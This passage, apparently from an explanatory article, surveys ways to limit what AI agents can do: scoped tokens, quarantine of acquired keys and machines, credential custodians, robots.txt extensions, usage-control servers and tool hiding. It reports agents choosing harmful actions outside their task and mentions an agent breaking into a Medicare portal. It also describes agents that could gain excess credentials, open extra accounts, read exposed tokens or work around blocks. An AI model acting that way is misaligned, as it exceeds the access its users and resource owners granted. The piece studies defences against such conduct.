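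The models chose an action outside the task 2,054 times. With a broad token, which didn't limit actions or resources, the service carried out 1,649 of these requests. Depending on the model, between 8.9% and 37.8% of valid decisions led to harmful actions. With tokens limited to the task's actions and resources, no request outside the task succeeded.

The count of zero harmful actions is less impressive than it sounds, because Hagverdiyev counted an action as harmful if it was outside the permitted list and the service carried it out, and the narrow tokens blocked everything outside that same list. He also wrote the list himself, and writing such a list is the hard part in practice. The test does show that the checks worked as designed and never blocked a permitted request.

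After a request was blocked, the models' next step was safe in about 54% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. They either made a permitted request or used no tool. The other cases mostly show that a block doesn't always lead an agent to act safely. The test gave each model only one more decision and didn't check whether it finished the task, so it can't show whether a persistent agent would eventually look for a way around the block.

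These were also attacks, not misreadings. An agent that cancels Dana's job by mistake uses the right command on the wrong object, and a list that permits commands on "jobs in this group" would allow it. Zhou and Zhang recommend testing for the unauthorized effects a system still makes possible, as well as checking what the agent did. By that standard, a cluster that lets any agent delete any job has a problem even if no agent has yet deleted the wrong one.

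### Accounts, keys and machines acquired along the way

A grant written at the start of a task may not include rules for things the agent obtains later. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated machine for reading data. The agent buys the right machine at the right price, but the machine comes with an administrator's credential that also lets the agent act on outside networks. Every check on the purchase succeeds, and the agent now has far more power than anyone meant to give it.

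Zhu and Wang separate getting a resource from being allowed to use it. New accounts, keys and machines first go into a quarantine that the agent can't open. Software reads the provider's records to find out what the resource can actually do, and the agent may use it for the task only if a second decision allows it. The agent never receives the key, only a reference that it can use through an intermediary.

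This also catches problems that a spending limit would miss. An agent could open four free accounts under different names when its user had allowed one, or get a refund for a purchase but keep a key that still works.

In tests of the rules, the system accepted all 20 safe sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a smaller test with real software containers (isolated environments for running programs), both safe cases ran and none of the 16 unsafe cases started a container without authorization. These results depend on strong assumptions, including that the provider's records are genuine and that everything the agent acquires passes through the intermediary.

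A system that issues credentials on request wouldn't necessarily control an agent's use of a colleague's token, because the agent could read the token from an old configuration file. Other designs surveyed by Zhou and Zhang keep a task's credentials with a custodian, which carries out approved operations without showing the agent any password. That protects the credentials the custodian holds, but not those people have left exposed elsewhere. To protect those, the system would have to limit which files the agent can read and which services it can contact.

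The agent's side also makes the second decision. It may decide that opening an account on a website is safe for the user's task, but that doesn't show whether the website's owner wanted agents to open accounts.

### What owners can do

Owners can publish instructions that software can read. The oldest common method is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages automated visitors should avoid. South and colleagues describe it as a guide, not a rule, because a program can ignore it. They propose adding a category called "AgentBot", which would direct agents to a separate part of the site designed for them. The site could then block mass copying, let people browse as usual, and ask each agent for its credentials before letting it do anything important. A website could adopt this easily, but it would mainly help with agents whose developers already want to cooperate.

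*From Access Control to Usage Control with User-Managed Access* (2026) describes a stronger arrangement, in which a server applies the owner's rules whenever someone requests access. The owner writes these rules as permissions and prohibitions in a standard language for digital rights. The server grants access only if a permission currently applies and no prohibition does. It therefore refuses requests the owner's rules don't cover, which suits property that people shouldn't touch without consent. By contrast, automated visitors generally treat whatever a robots.txt file doesn't mention as open.

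A service can also hide tools that an agent isn't permitted to use. Under *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), when an agent asks a service what it can do, the service lists only the permitted tools. The service checks permissions again when the agent reads data, and can black out sensitive fields. An agent that never sees a "delete" command has one less shortcut to consider, though it might still guess that the command exists.

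A signed token can prove that a visitor is a particular user's agent, but even better credentials wouldn't show whether a visitor who presents none is a person or an agent that has chosen not to identify itself. A store could require all visitors to prove they are human, but then every customer would have to identify themselves just to keep out a few agents. Published rules also don't stop an agent that breaks in, as one did at the Medicare portal. Courts haven't fully settled whether a platform may legally exclude an agent that has identified itself.

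The most useful step for a research group with a cluster is for the administrator to give each member a separate account and let only the person who submitted a job cancel it. Even if an agent running under the user's account read the whole queue and picked the job with the closest name, the cluster would not let it delete Dana's job. But nobody could then cancel a runaway job while its owner was on holiday, unless the group gave an administrator that power or let members share control of particular jobs when submitting them.
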